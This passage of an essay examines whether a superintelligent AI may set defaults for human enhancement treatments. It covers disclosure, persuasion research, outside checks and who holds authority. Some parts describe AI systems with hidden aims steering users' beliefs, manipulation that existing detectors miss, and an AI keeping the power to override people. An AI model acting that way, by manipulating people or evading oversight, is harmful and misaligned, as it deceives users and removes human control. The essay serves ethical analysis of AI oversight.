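An enhancement default can't be legitimate without openness, since nobody can opt out of a treatment they don't know about. But openness alone is not enough. People who learn that a default is influencing them mostly keep it anyway, and a superintelligence could probably explain any default persuasively, whether or not the explanation was true. An AI that wanted people to stay in control would therefore also have to accept outside checks, the most dependable of which work even if nobody can follow the AI's reasoning.

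### The publicity principle

The publicity principle forbids an architect to use any method that it would be unwilling to defend openly to the people affected. Thaler and Sunstein took the principle from the philosopher John Rawls and adopted it in *Nudge* as a limit on governments. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose to govern their society's main institutions, assuming everyone would know what those principles were. A principle that worked only while people were unaware of it would fail this condition. Thaler and Sunstein extended his idea from the basic rules of a society to the design of pension forms and cafeterias.

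They give two reasons for the principle. A government that acts in secret risks embarrassment if found out, and it disrespects its citizens by treating them as tools. The first reason might not apply to a superintelligence, which could perhaps keep a secret indefinitely, but the second still would.

An architect can also be willing to defend a method without ever disclosing it. The AI might sincerely believe that it could justify the tablet's default to anyone, and still send a letter that gives no reasons. The principle therefore has to require actual disclosure, and even that may not be enough. Thaler and Sunstein object to a government using subliminal advertising to reduce crime, even if it announces this in advance, because such influence is "invisible and thus impossible to monitor" (quoted in Pelle Hansen's blog post *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation*). In *Nudge and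 the manipulation of choice*, Hansen and Jespersen (2013) likewise argue that a nudge can satisfy the publicity principle and still be unacceptable.

### Announcing a policy or marking each nudge

The subliminal messages show why it matters what an architect discloses. The philosopher Luc Bovens distinguishes two kinds of openness, which he calls type and token interference transparency. As Michaelsen (2024) describes in *Transparency and nudging*, type transparency might mean that officials state in public records that they use nudges, whether or not anyone can spot a particular one. Token transparency might mean that they make each nudge apparent to people when they encounter it. Hansen's blog post sets a standard similar to token transparency. People should be able to work out from the nudge itself who is behind it, what that person intends and how the nudge is supposed to change their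 behaviour.

For an AI that adapts its letters, disclosing the general practice is very different from disclosing each nudge. Suppose it publishes a notice that it adjusts the timing of its messages to suit each recipient. The notice is true and sounds considerate, but it doesn't explain why Tomas's letter about the memory tablet arrived when it did. To disclose that nudge, the AI would have to tell him in the letter that it chose this hour because he would be tired, worried about dementia and less likely to refuse. No well-meaning architect would be willing to send that sentence, so requiring it would stop the practice, while requiring only the general notice would not.

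Even if an architect is open about each nudge, the people who receive it still have a lot to do. Ivanković defends a principle of "watchfulness", under which institutions create conditions that let people fit nudges into their own plans. Watchful people also need some way to act on what they notice. Critics fear that nudging lets a government impose its will on citizens who can't easily control it. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, replies that governments can avoid this if their nudges are transparent and under democratic control. A superintelligence could meet the transparency condition by writing a frank letter about its defaults, but democratic control would require that voters could actually remove a default they disliked.

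### Does disclosure weaken a default?

In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) suspected that openness would make nudges less effective. He thought the psychological mechanisms behind them "typically work better in the dark", because people who understand what is influencing them try to correct for it. One of his examples is a buyer who adds an expensive radio to a new car, though she would never spend that much on the same radio a day later. Once someone points this out, she tries to make her choices consistent.

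In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and his co-authors tested whether defaults still influence people who have been told about them. Participants filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that tells doctors which treatments a person would want if they became too ill to say. Some forms preselected options that favoured prolonging life, and others preselected options that favoured comfort. The researchers told participants about the defaults either before they chose or afterwards, when they could revise their answers. The defaults still influenced their choices.

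Later experiments mostly agree. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 results from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. In each study, some people got a nudge with a message disclosing something about it, and others got the same nudge without the message. Disclosure made nudges slightly more effective at changing behaviour, by 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). It had no clear effect on people's intentions or on their opinions of the nudge.

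The small gain may not be real. Two corrections for publication bias reduced it to roughly zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. Bruns and colleagues found that open and hidden nudges did equally well in studies that also included a group with no nudge. Some of the disclosures also included an outright request to help the researchers. The safest reading is that disclosure doesn't greatly weaken defaults, at least in the conditions studied so far.

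Those conditions are narrow. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 results, which makes the analysis unusually relevant here, but most of the choices were hypothetical or had small stakes. Only two experiments were field trials with real consequences. Both concerned food, and their combined effect was 0.02, or practically nothing. A person deciding whether to halt her ageing might pay much more attention to a disclosure than someone filling in an online survey.

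### Why an unchanged effect is not reassuring

These results suggest that an architect can be open about a default and still be effective, which is less encouraging for anyone who hoped disclosure would give people back control. If telling people about a default changed their choices, its earlier success must have depended partly on their ignorance. But if their choices stay the same, they may have thought about the default and agreed with it, or the disclosure may not have affected whatever makes the default influential.

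The example of 1,000 people who receive letters about the tablet shows how the second could happen. Under opt-out, 450 of them take a tablet they don't want because refusing it feels like too much trouble. Suppose the AI now truthfully explains in the letter that it made the tablet the default because most people never fill in forms. All 450 learn something true about themselves, but they still take the tablet because the form is as tedious as before.

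Disclosure is more useful to people who misunderstand the default. Someone who assumed that the tablet was compulsory, or that her doctor had recommended it, can correct her mistake. But disclosure may strengthen the default's influence on people who follow the AI's advice, because telling them that the AI chose it for their benefit makes the recommendation explicit.

The AI could find out which of these was happening by asking a random sample of people who kept the default to choose again, with nothing preselected and no form to complete. If nearly all chose the tablet, the default would have overridden few people's wishes, but if half declined it, the disclosure had not given them control.

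### What people think of hidden influence

People seem to prefer influence they can notice, though not always. Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013), in *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, surveyed 2,775 people in the United States and Canada. Each imagined choosing between two employers or two credit card companies, one of which had a programme to improve its employees' or customers' decisions. In one version, a company cafeteria displayed the nutritional content of all its food. In the other, it put crisps and chocolate bars where they were harder to reach.

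In four of the five scenarios (eating, shopping, exercise and investment), respondents preferred programmes that worked on conscious thought. They showed no such preference in the fifth, which concerned productivity at work. They also tended to prefer programmes under which they thought their decisions would reflect their authentic preferences.

The figure of four out of five excludes everyone who misjudged how the programme worked. With them included, the difference for eating disappeared. The excluded group was large because half of those who read about a subconscious influence rated it as more conscious than subconscious, even though the survey had just described it to them. This suggests that an AI can't meet its duty of openness merely by mentioning its methods somewhere in the letter.

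### Should compulsory enhancement be secret?

The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield defends the opposite of the publicity principle for one kind of enhancement. Crutchfield (2019), in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, begins from Persson and Savulescu's claim that everyone should have to take treatments that improve their moral motives. He argues as follows:

1. Suppose that compulsory moral enhancement is safe, effective and necessary to prevent "ultimate harm", meaning a catastrophe that would destroy humanity or leave its survivors with lives not worth living.
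2. A programme that protects whole populations from harm belongs to public health, so the values of public health ethics should govern it.
3. A secret programme would do better on utility, liberty, equality and fairness. Fewer people would evade it, the authorities would have nobody to fine or imprison, and nobody would suffer from knowing that it was happening.
4. An open programme would do better on transparency and perhaps on trust and solidarity, but these matter less.
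5. If moral enhancement should be compulsory, it should therefore be secret.

He imagines doctors giving the treatment to children along with their vaccines, without telling the parents or entering it in the medical records. He also thinks secrecy would be better for autonomy in one respect. A woman who didn't know that a drug had made her kinder would accept the kindness as hers, which she might struggle to do if she knew.

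Zambrano (2019), in *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*, objects to the second premise and to the claim about autonomy. In his view, public health measures may restrict liberty only if the harm is specific, its mechanism is identifiable, and direct evidence shows that it is imminent or would be imminent without the measure. "Ultimate harm" could be anything from a plague to climate change, so it fails all three conditions. On autonomy, he argues that people who know about the treatment can examine their new desires and reject them. If an evil genius secretly gave people cruel desires, those desires wouldn't become their own just because nobody noticed the change.

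Crutchfield replies in *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* that Zambrano's conditions would also rule out tobacco taxes, fluoridation and quarantine for a newly discovered disease. That criticism is fair, but his answer on autonomy is harder to accept. He points out that outside influences cause all our mental states, as when a display of watermelons at the front of a shop makes someone want one, and concludes that even the evil genius's victims would have authentic desires. But the shopper, unlike those victims, can see who put the watermelons there and can walk past them.

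Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, adds that the same reasoning would make desires produced by brainwashing authentic. He also doubts Zambrano's view that people could reject desires the treatment had given them, since knowing where a deep moral commitment came from doesn't make it go away. He argues that openness does protect people's ability to refuse the treatment.

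Austin-Eames also objects that secrecy would reduce the chance of catastrophe by an unknown amount, and only a large enough reduction could justify the damage to trust. He compares secrecy to disguising Covid vaccines as flu vaccines in Britain, where about 3 percent of people were refusing Covid vaccines in the summer of 2021. The government would have gained little extra protection and risked a furious reaction when the truth emerged. He doesn't claim to have shown that an open programme would be better overall, only that Crutchfield hasn't shown that a secret one would be.

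Crutchfield acknowledged in 2019 that his conclusion might lead readers to reject compulsion instead of accepting secrecy. His book *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021) argues outright for both compulsion and secrecy. Rejecting compulsion is the more reasonable response. A programme that works best in secret does so partly because many people would refuse it if they could, and their likely refusal is a reason to doubt the programme.

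His proposal also shows how little a weak version of the publicity principle requires. Crutchfield has defended secret enhancement openly, in a journal and a book. A parliament could debate his policy and pass it into law, and people would still not know which vaccine contained the drug. If the tablet, the edit and the ageing treatment were kept secret, they would also no longer be defaults, because people can't decline something they have never heard of. None of the three is needed to save humanity, so an AI that hid them couldn't appeal to his first premise.

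### When the explanation itself persuades

A superintelligence would explain its defaults to people who are much worse at arguing than it is. AI systems far short of superintelligence are already more persuasive in writing than skilled people.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who picked the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

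| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7 pence, although the fundraisers' firm had collected money for the charity for years.

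The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how far people's opinions moved, and the total number of claims predicted this better than the number of accurate ones.

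Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

This is awkward for the publicity principle, because a more complete explanation usually contains more claims. An AI that disclosed everything about the ageing treatment might persuade people partly through the number of claims it made, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the explanation was true. The AI could limit this effect by keeping its explanations short and giving people time to reply. But a superintelligence might be much more persuasive in 50 words than any debater, so a word limit that works for present systems might not work for it.

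The experiments are limited evidence about enhancement. The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers about policy, and they might resist persuasion more if the subject were their own brain. Nobody told them whether they were talking to an AI, though Hackenburg and colleagues note that other researchers have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. When participants rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4.

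### Developers' own disclosure rules

AI developers already use something like the publicity principle. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. It adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, instead forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and count concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering.

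Anthropic's test would catch the letter timed for Tomas's worst evening, but it might miss a frank letter about the tablet, because an AI that sincerely thought the tablet would do people good could be comfortable saying why it had chosen opt-out. OpenAI's rule doesn't depend on the AI's comfort, but a well-meaning AI could believe it was serving people's interests and had no agenda, and the rule would then depend on whether it was right. Both companies wrote these passages mainly for conversations with users, not for an AI that runs clinics. In both cases the AI applies the rule to itself, so somebody else has to check the result.

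### Checks that don't rely on the AI's word

Outside checks differ in how much they require people to understand. A check that requires people to follow a superintelligence's reasoning might fail just when that reasoning is most advanced.

| Check | Does anyone have to understand the AI's reasons? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors who review its reasoning | Yes | The reasoning may be beyond them |
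| Auditors who measure results | No | Some harms appear late, or nobody thinks to measure them |
| Rival AI advisers | Partly | People must still decide which adviser to trust |
| Published data on who opts out | No | Persuasion can also produce high uptake |
| Cooling-off period | No | The AI can persuade people again afterwards |

Auditors should read what the AI sends people and also measure how it affects them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 1,035 people asked an AI for everyday advice. Some of them used a version with a hidden aim, such as selling something. Scores from existing methods for detecting manipulative language did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. AI models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but some consistently overestimated it and others underestimated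 it. An auditor who approved the tablet letter because it contained no manipulative phrases could therefore miss most of its influence.

**Rival AI advisers** could check calculations and point out omissions that no human would notice. But two systems with similar training may make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence. If they disagree in front of a patient, she may side with the more persuasive one, and participants in the persuasion experiments were bad at telling accurate claims from false ones. Rivals would be more useful if they had to settle factual disputes with tests whose results people could see, such as measuring whether patients' memories had improved by the amount the AI predicted.

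Published opt-out data would show who refuses, how long refusing takes and whether some groups give up more often than others. The figures would be more informative if the AI randomly assigned some towns to opt-in and others to opt-out. In the example of 1,000 people, uptake would be 20 percent in the opt-in towns and 90 percent in the opt-out towns, and anyone could see that most of the uptake in the opt-out towns was due to the default. This comparison couldn't detect persuasion that worked equally well in both groups.

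**A cooling-off period** would require the AI to stay silent for several months between explaining the edit and asking for a decision. By the time people chose, most of the immediate effect of its persuasion would probably have worn off. But the effect of a true explanation may fade as quickly as that of a false one, and people waiting for the ageing treatment would continue to age.

These checks achieve little unless someone can act on the results. The simplest arrangement would be a rule agreed in advance and enforced by people the AI doesn't control. For instance, if uptake in the opt-out towns were more than twice as high as in the opt-in towns, every town would switch to opt-in. Voters could apply that rule by comparing two numbers, even if the AI had a good explanation for the difference.

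## Does knowing better entitle an AI to set the default?

Knowing better does not entitle an AI to set the default for enhancement. Superior knowledge could make the AI an excellent adviser, and weakens one well-known argument for letting people choose for themselves. But the right to decide what happens to people who don't make a choice must come from those people, or from an institution they can overrule. An AI that set the default on its own authority would have uncontrolled power over them, even if it always used that power kindly.

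### The argument from knowledge

John Stuart Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek defended free choice partly because people usually know their own circumstances best. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill wrote that a person's "means of knowledge" about her own life far exceed anyone else's, and that outsiders must rely on "general presumptions" that may not fit her. Hayek argued that knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" is scattered among millions of people, so no central planner can collect it.

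A superintelligence might collect a great deal of it. It could remember a woman's medical history better than she does and notice mistakes she makes every year. This suggests an argument for letting it decide:

1. People should make their own decisions because they know most about their own lives.
2. A superintelligence would know more about a person's life than she does.
3. It should therefore decide for her, or at least set the default.

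The conclusion doesn't follow. If the woman no longer knows the most about her own case, she has lost one reason why the decision should be hers. She may have others, and losing that one doesn't give anyone else the right to decide for her. An accountant often knows more about a client's finances than the client does, but still may not move the client's money without permission.

The second premise is also open to doubt. The AI would certainly know more about what the ageing treatment does to a body. But whether a woman should live for centuries depends partly on what she wants from such a long life, and if she has never thought about it, she may not yet have a preference for the AI to know.

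### Sunstein's Choice Engines

Sunstein (2024) makes the most detailed proposal for using an AI's knowledge to steer people. *Brave New World?* describes a Choice Engine, which takes some information about a person and recommends what she should choose. Someone who wants a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours gets a short list. Sunstein also asked ChatGPT which breed would suit a suburban homeowner who likes large dogs, and thought the answer excellent.

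He argues mainly that the same measure can help some people and harm others. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people who struggle with it. Some households would pay not to receive reports on their energy use. Automatic enrolment can harm people who would be better off opting out but never do. An AI that knew enough about each person could step in only where doing so would help.

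Choice Engines vary in how paternalistic they are. One that only lists suitable options isn't paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic engine puts obstacles in front of choices it rates as bad, such as extra clicks or a confirmation prompt. A highly paternalistic one forbids those choices or makes them extremely difficult.

Sunstein usually wants people to remain free to choose, but he calls the case for this freedom "only a presumption". It might be overridden where present bias, the habit of giving too much weight to the short term, leads many people to seriously harm their future selves. His main example is fuel economy. The Obama administration valued the benefits of its fuel standards at $633 billion over fifteen years, and 84 percent of that was money drivers would save on petrol. A mandate would make buyers better off if they had overlooked those savings, but it might not if they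 knew about them and preferred a faster car. One study he cites found that buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as worth only 16 to 39 cents off the price of a car, while others found buyers quite attentive to these costs. He therefore insists that regulators demonstrate present bias before relying on it.

The stakes are higher with the ageing treatment, since a man who puts it off to avoid an unpleasant afternoon could lose decades, but the same reasoning is harder to apply. Sunstein acknowledges that his argument treats a person as one self over time, who should care about all of his own future. This assumption is easy to accept for a driver who will be buying petrol in five years, but much less obvious for a man of forty who might live to four hundred, so the AI can't simply treat his indifference to the later centuries as a mistake.

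Sunstein's papers have widened the proposal over time. *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) focused on the harm that consumers do to their future selves. *Brave New World?* (2025) added harm to other people, so an engine might count the damage from a car's carbon emissions when deciding whether to recommend it. *Liberal AI* (2026) draws on Mill and Hayek and presents Choice Engines as a way to serve the autonomy and dignity that liberals care about.

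All of these papers warn of dangers. An engine that relies on a few crude facts, such as age and income, may misjudge people. An AI may have its own biases, perhaps including some that no human shares. Its designers may want to exploit its users. When Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling expensive cars, it supplied ten techniques and some remarks about ethics. A well-meaning and competent superintelligence would avoid most of these dangers, but even a Choice Engine that works perfectly faces an objection.

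### What choosing does for the chooser

*Brave New Nudge*, from the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for people building AI, makes that objection. It argues that Sunstein has taken only half of what Mill and Hayek said. Mill also thought people develop judgement by using it, as they develop muscles, so choosing is good for them even when somebody else would have chosen better. Sunstein himself observes that "the words of On Liberty are epistemic, but the music is romantic". Similarly, the scattered knowledge Hayek described is created as people try things and live with the results.

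On this view, a woman loses almost nothing by accepting an engine's advice on one car, but if she accepts its advice on every important decision for ten years, she may no longer have the judgement to opt out well, even though she can still do so at any time. Deferring also gives her less practice, so the engine outperforms her by a wider margin and deferring becomes more sensible.

There is some evidence that help from AI can have this effect. Cosmos Institute cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice work and 17 percent lower on an exam they took without it. But students who used a version designed to give hints instead of answers showed little of this loss, so the damage may depend on how the AI helps. People also delegate many decisions to doctors and mechanics without losing their judgement, and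 may use the time they save to think about things that matter more to them.

The objection is therefore strongest against an AI that sets defaults in every part of life. A default for the tablet alone would deprive people of very little practice in making decisions. The permanent edit might even strengthen the faculties Mill cared about, although a person who reasons brilliantly but never has to decide anything would still lack that practice.

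Cosmos Institute makes another point that applies to a single default. Choice Engines are supposed to steer people towards what they would choose with good information and no biases, so somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. Suppose a woman wants to grow old because she admired how her mother aged. An AI could classify this wish as status quo bias and set the default against it, or as one of her values and leave it alone. More data about her wouldn't settle this, because the question is which of her attitudes ought to count.

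### Yudkowsky on harmful options and untimely gifts

In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives a different reason to doubt that an AI should offer people everything. Unlike a perfectly rational agent, people can be worse off for having a bad option even if they don't take it. He imagines a computer game with a corridor that leads past all the enemies and straight to the prize. The game would be less fun with the corridor always in view, even for a player who never took it. Velleman's argument about euthanasia has a similar structure. Yudkowsky also recalls an experiment in which people who turned down a cookie did worse on later mental tests, but psychologists have since had trouble repeating results of that kind.

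He then considers an agent so far above humans that it sees them as "flawed algorithms". It would be "second-knowing" their decisions rather than second-guessing them. He asks whether it would be kind to offer people choices that they will certainly get wrong. He doesn't think such an agent should take away all their choices, since that wouldn't help them either.

In another essay from 2008, Yudkowsky accepts that a benevolent superintelligence might decline to offer some options. He remarks that nobody calls gravity a tyrant for not asking whether they would like to float off into space. He compares people who object to such limits with someone who is afraid of flying and drives across the country because he wants to feel in control, although driving is more likely to kill him.

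In the same essay, Yudkowsky objects to giving people powers they haven't grown into. He discusses a novel by John C. Wright in which benevolent machines do whatever an adult asks, including rewriting his mind, and nobody may stop him from ruining himself in one rash moment. Yudkowsky would make such powers harder to get. People who wanted to edit their own brains would first have to study neuroscience, and the more dangerous the change, the less help they would receive. He hopes that by the time people were clever enough to do something terrible to themselves, they would also be clever enough not to. He thinks stopping people from using powers they developed themselves is quite different from giving them dangerous powers from above.

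His willingness to let an AI withhold options supports steering, since offering an option with a default set against it is hardly worse than withholding it. But this reasoning goes too far, because refusing the ageing treatment is also an option. If the AI knows that a man will refuse by mistake, the reasoning would let it withhold the opt-out too. An AI that acted on "second-knowing" alone would have no reason to stop at a default when it could compel him.

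Yudkowsky's objection to untimely gifts, however, counts against making enhancement the default. The permanent edit is the clearest case, because people who had only failed to reply would acquire mental powers they hadn't asked for, let alone worked for, whereas an offer would require them to say yes. The tablet is a smaller gift that soon wears off. The ageing treatment barely counts as a power, since it lets a person do little that she couldn't do before, except go on living.

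A defender of the edit could reply that people need better reasoning to handle other powers safely. Yudkowsky does expect minds to keep growing, at a rate that is good for them. But his view favours small improvements with time to get used to each, and the edit makes one large change in an afternoon.

A reader of *Harmful Options* asked whom people would trust to remove their choices. One reply says that adults are very rarely justified in doing this to other adults who haven't chosen to trust them. It makes an exception for parents and young children, because parents know far more and have strong motives to care for the child, and because humans have long experience of the arrangement. A superintelligence would know far more than the adults it governed, and this report assumes that it would care about them, but nobody has any experience of living under one.

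### Control without malice

Evidence that people make mistakes doesn't settle who should decide for them. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, describes three responses to the same research. They differ mostly about authority. Coercive paternalists think the research strengthens the case for mandates and bans, libertarian paternalists think it justifies nudges, and antipaternalists resist both.

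Philosophers in the republican tradition in political philosophy think that power over another person can make her unfree even if nobody abuses it. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea to Rome. A free Roman could make a standard range of choices whatever other people wished, while a slave's choices depended on his master's wishes even if his master allowed him a lot of latitude. In Pettit's modern version, one person dominates another to the extent that he has a power, which she does not control, to interfere in her choices.

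Suppose the AI set every default exactly as each person would have wanted. If freedom means only that nobody interferes, no one has lost any freedom. On Pettit's view, everyone still lives at the AI's discretion, because it could change the defaults tomorrow and they couldn't stop it. Yudkowsky's comparison with gravity therefore fails, because gravity restricts people but has no will to impose on them.

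Schmidt's reply, that citizens can control their government's nudges, depends on what counts as control. He borrows an example from Pettit. A man who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to the cupboard where he keeps sweets, and they agree that he can have it back at 24 hours' notice. She interferes with what he eats, but on his terms. Control also doesn't have to be constant. A rider who lets her horse wander is still in control if she can turn it when she wants to.

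Schmidt argues that when a government sets defaults, it must be open about them and also give citizens an equal share of influence over which nudges it uses. That influence must actually direct the outcome. Elections alone aren't enough, so courts and regulators must be able to check the government, and groups such as consumer and patients' organisations must be able to contest what it does. Citizens' control must also continue after a nudge begins, so agreeing to it once does not make it acceptable for ever.

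Continuing control would be the hardest condition for a superintelligence to meet. Parliament might vote to end the default for the memory tablet when the AI thinks this is a mistake. If the AI complies only because it feels like it, people are in the position of a slave with an indulgent master. They need a way to end the default that doesn't depend on the AI's goodwill. For example, human staff could run the clinics and stop giving out tablets when parliament told them to.

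An AI that ran every clinic itself would need nobody's cooperation, which may justify demanding more of it than we do of generals. Most armies could overthrow their governments, and their generals obey partly because they choose to. But a general who wanted to seize power would need thousands of soldiers to go along with him, and many might refuse. Keeping human staff in the clinics would provide some of the same protection.

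Philosophers also dispute how much domination matters. Pettit notes that Niko Kolodny (2023) has challenged the role republicans give it in deciding what the state should do for its citizens. Other things surely matter too. A man who would otherwise die of old age could reasonably accept a good deal of domination in exchange for the ageing treatment. But he doesn't have to, because the AI can offer him the treatment without controlling what happens to everyone who stays silent.

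### Who else could set the default?

A legislature is the obvious alternative. LSE's *The Power to Nudge* (2018), a shorter version of Schmidt's argument, gives the example of the Dutch upper house, which voted 38 to 36 in February 2018 to make organ donation the default. That two-vote margin set the default for everyone in the country who stated no choice. The legislators knew far less than a superintelligence would, but a legislature could ask the AI for advice and still make the decision itself, and voters could later elect one that would reverse it.

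Democratic control answers the objection about domination, but it doesn't show that the default is right. A majority has no better claim than an AI to alter a healthy woman's brain, and if she has said nothing, she hasn't consented to either of them doing it. A change of government also wouldn't help her if she had already had the edit.

**Communities** could set their own defaults. Schmidt notes that schools, hospitals and workplaces can often control nudges more closely than a national government can. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, apply a similar idea to AI. They want AI systems to help people flourish, with oversight spread across many centres instead of one. They contrast "consented guidance", in which a person authorises an AI to help her live up to her own longer-term goals, with "technocratic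 imposition", in which someone else sets her goals.

Having different defaults in different places would preserve some of what Mill called experiments of living. If one town treated people who said nothing and the next left them alone, residents of both could see how their neighbours were getting on. *Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, a review of Sunstein's book *On Liberalism*, finds a tension between his support for such experiments and his willingness to let the state work out what is good for people. A single AI setting one default everywhere would make that tension much worse. But *Positive Alignment* gives control to "individual users and communities", and a user can disagree with their community. A congregation might choose opt-in for its members to show that it disapproved of the ageing treatment. A member who wanted the treatment would then need to be able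 to request it without the congregation's permission.

Families have a strong claim to choose for someone only when she can't decide for herself. Parents make medical decisions for small children, though even they shouldn't choose the ageing treatment, which would keep a six-year-old at six. An adult's relatives often have interests of their own. A son might want his mother to live for centuries, or he might want to inherit her house sooner. A wife may know her husband better than he knows himself, but hardly anyone thinks this knowledge entitles her to have his brain edited.

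The best person to set a default is usually the person it will apply to. Ruth could leave a standing instruction to give her the tablet even if she ignores the letter about it, or never to treat her unless she has said yes aloud. Schmidt calls such arrangements "choices over choices". As with the key to the sweet cupboard, the AI acts on her terms and she can change them. An instruction about the edit would need more care, because she can't take it back once the clinic has acted on it.

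Many people would never leave an instruction, and some rule has to cover them. A legislature has the best claim to write that rule, because it is the only one of these bodies that all those people help control.

### What superior knowledge does license

A doctor who notices a suspicious mole on a stranger's back at the beach may tell him, and probably should, but she may not remove it while he is asleep. An AI that knows far more than any doctor has stronger reasons to speak up, but its knowledge gives it no more right than she has to operate without his consent.

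The AI should therefore inform people, and sometimes warn them. If a man of fifty is putting off the ageing treatment because he wrongly believes he can get the lost years back later, the AI should phone him rather than leave the correction in a leaflet. It should also tell a woman before she accepts the permanent edit if it expects her to regret it, even if it thinks most people would benefit.

Knowing more also makes an AI a good choice for people who want someone else to decide. Ruth might tire of the yearly letter about the tablet and ask the AI to decide for her. It could then use everything it knew, including things about her that she had never noticed. But the request has to be her own. If the AI had spent a month persuading her to hand over the decision, it would have come close to taking the decision from her. Her permission also covers only what she had in mind, so a request about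 the tablet doesn't let the AI decide about the edit. She must be able to withdraw that permission whenever she likes.

Some people will want help without losing the habit of deciding for themselves. The AI could give them the facts and withhold its recommendation until they have formed their own view.

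## Is it better to make people choose?

People would disagree so much about enhancement that asking them is usually better than setting a default. A question with a deadline stops people from putting off the decision without pushing them all towards the same answer. Forcing them to reply is harder to justify, because some have good reasons for not wanting to decide. Some people would never answer, however well an AI asked, so it would still need a default for them.

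### Four ways of asking

The simplest ways to ask are active choice and mandated choice, in which people have to answer. The AI can also word the options so that one sounds better, or let people ask for the default. *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism* (Sunstein, 2014) calls the last approach "simplified active choosing".

| Form | Possible answers about the yearly tablet | If she ignores the question |
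|---|---|---|
| Active choice | "Yes" or "No" | A fallback rule applies |
| Mandated choice | "Yes" or "No" | She pays a penalty, or goes without something else until she answers |
| Slanted wording | "Yes, I want to remember more" or "No, I don't mind forgetting things" | A fallback rule applies |
| Simplified active choosing | "Yes", "No" or "Give me the default" | A fallback rule applies |

If the wording is slanted, a woman who likes her memory as it is has to sign a sentence that makes her sound careless. The AI could give her the same information by listing the tablet's effects above two plain boxes. Some American organ donor forms soften the refusal instead. *Don't Take 'No' For An Answer* (Kessler and Roth, 2014) lists the wording as "No, not at this time" in Maryland and "Skip this question" in New York. These options are gentler, but they present every refusal as temporary.

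Mandated choice needs some way to make people answer. Australia penalises people who don't vote, and a state could refuse to issue a driving licence until the applicant answers a question about organ donation. Sunstein points out that withholding something is strongly coercive when people can't easily do without it. A clinic that wouldn't set a woman's broken leg until she had decided about the tablet would be coercing her. If patients who refuse a treatment should still get their other care, so should patients who don't answer a letter about it.

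### A firm that required a decision

The best evidence on required decisions comes from a natural experiment at a large American financial company. Until November 1997, the company gave new employees a form and 30 days to say whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. After that, employees who wanted to join had to phone. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) compares people hired between January and July 1997 with people hired in the same months of 1998.

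After three months, 69 percent of the employees who had to decide were in the plan, against 41 percent of those who could wait. Those who could wait took two and a half years to reach 69 percent. After three and a half years the gap had shrunk to 5 percentage points, so the requirement mostly made people act sooner. Employees who decided within a month chose savings rates much like those that similar colleagues reached in their own time, so having to decide doesn't seem to have made them careless.

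Only 5 percent of employees failed to return the form, although the company didn't penalise them for it. Carroll and colleagues think most people complied because the form came in a packet with legally required tax papers and because the personnel department sent reminders.

This comparison comes from one company, which didn't assign people to the two systems at random. Replacing a paper form with a telephone number may also have discouraged some people from enrolling. But the company also made the plan more attractive at the same time, which should have increased enrolment in the 1998 group. The effect of requiring a decision may therefore have been larger than 28 points.

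### Why two boxes did no better than one

Results for organ donation seem to contradict this. In an experiment by Johnson and Goldstein, 42 percent of people said they would register as donors when they had to opt in, and 79 percent when they had to answer yes or no. The choices were hypothetical, but California and New York later changed their forms to ask for a yes or no.

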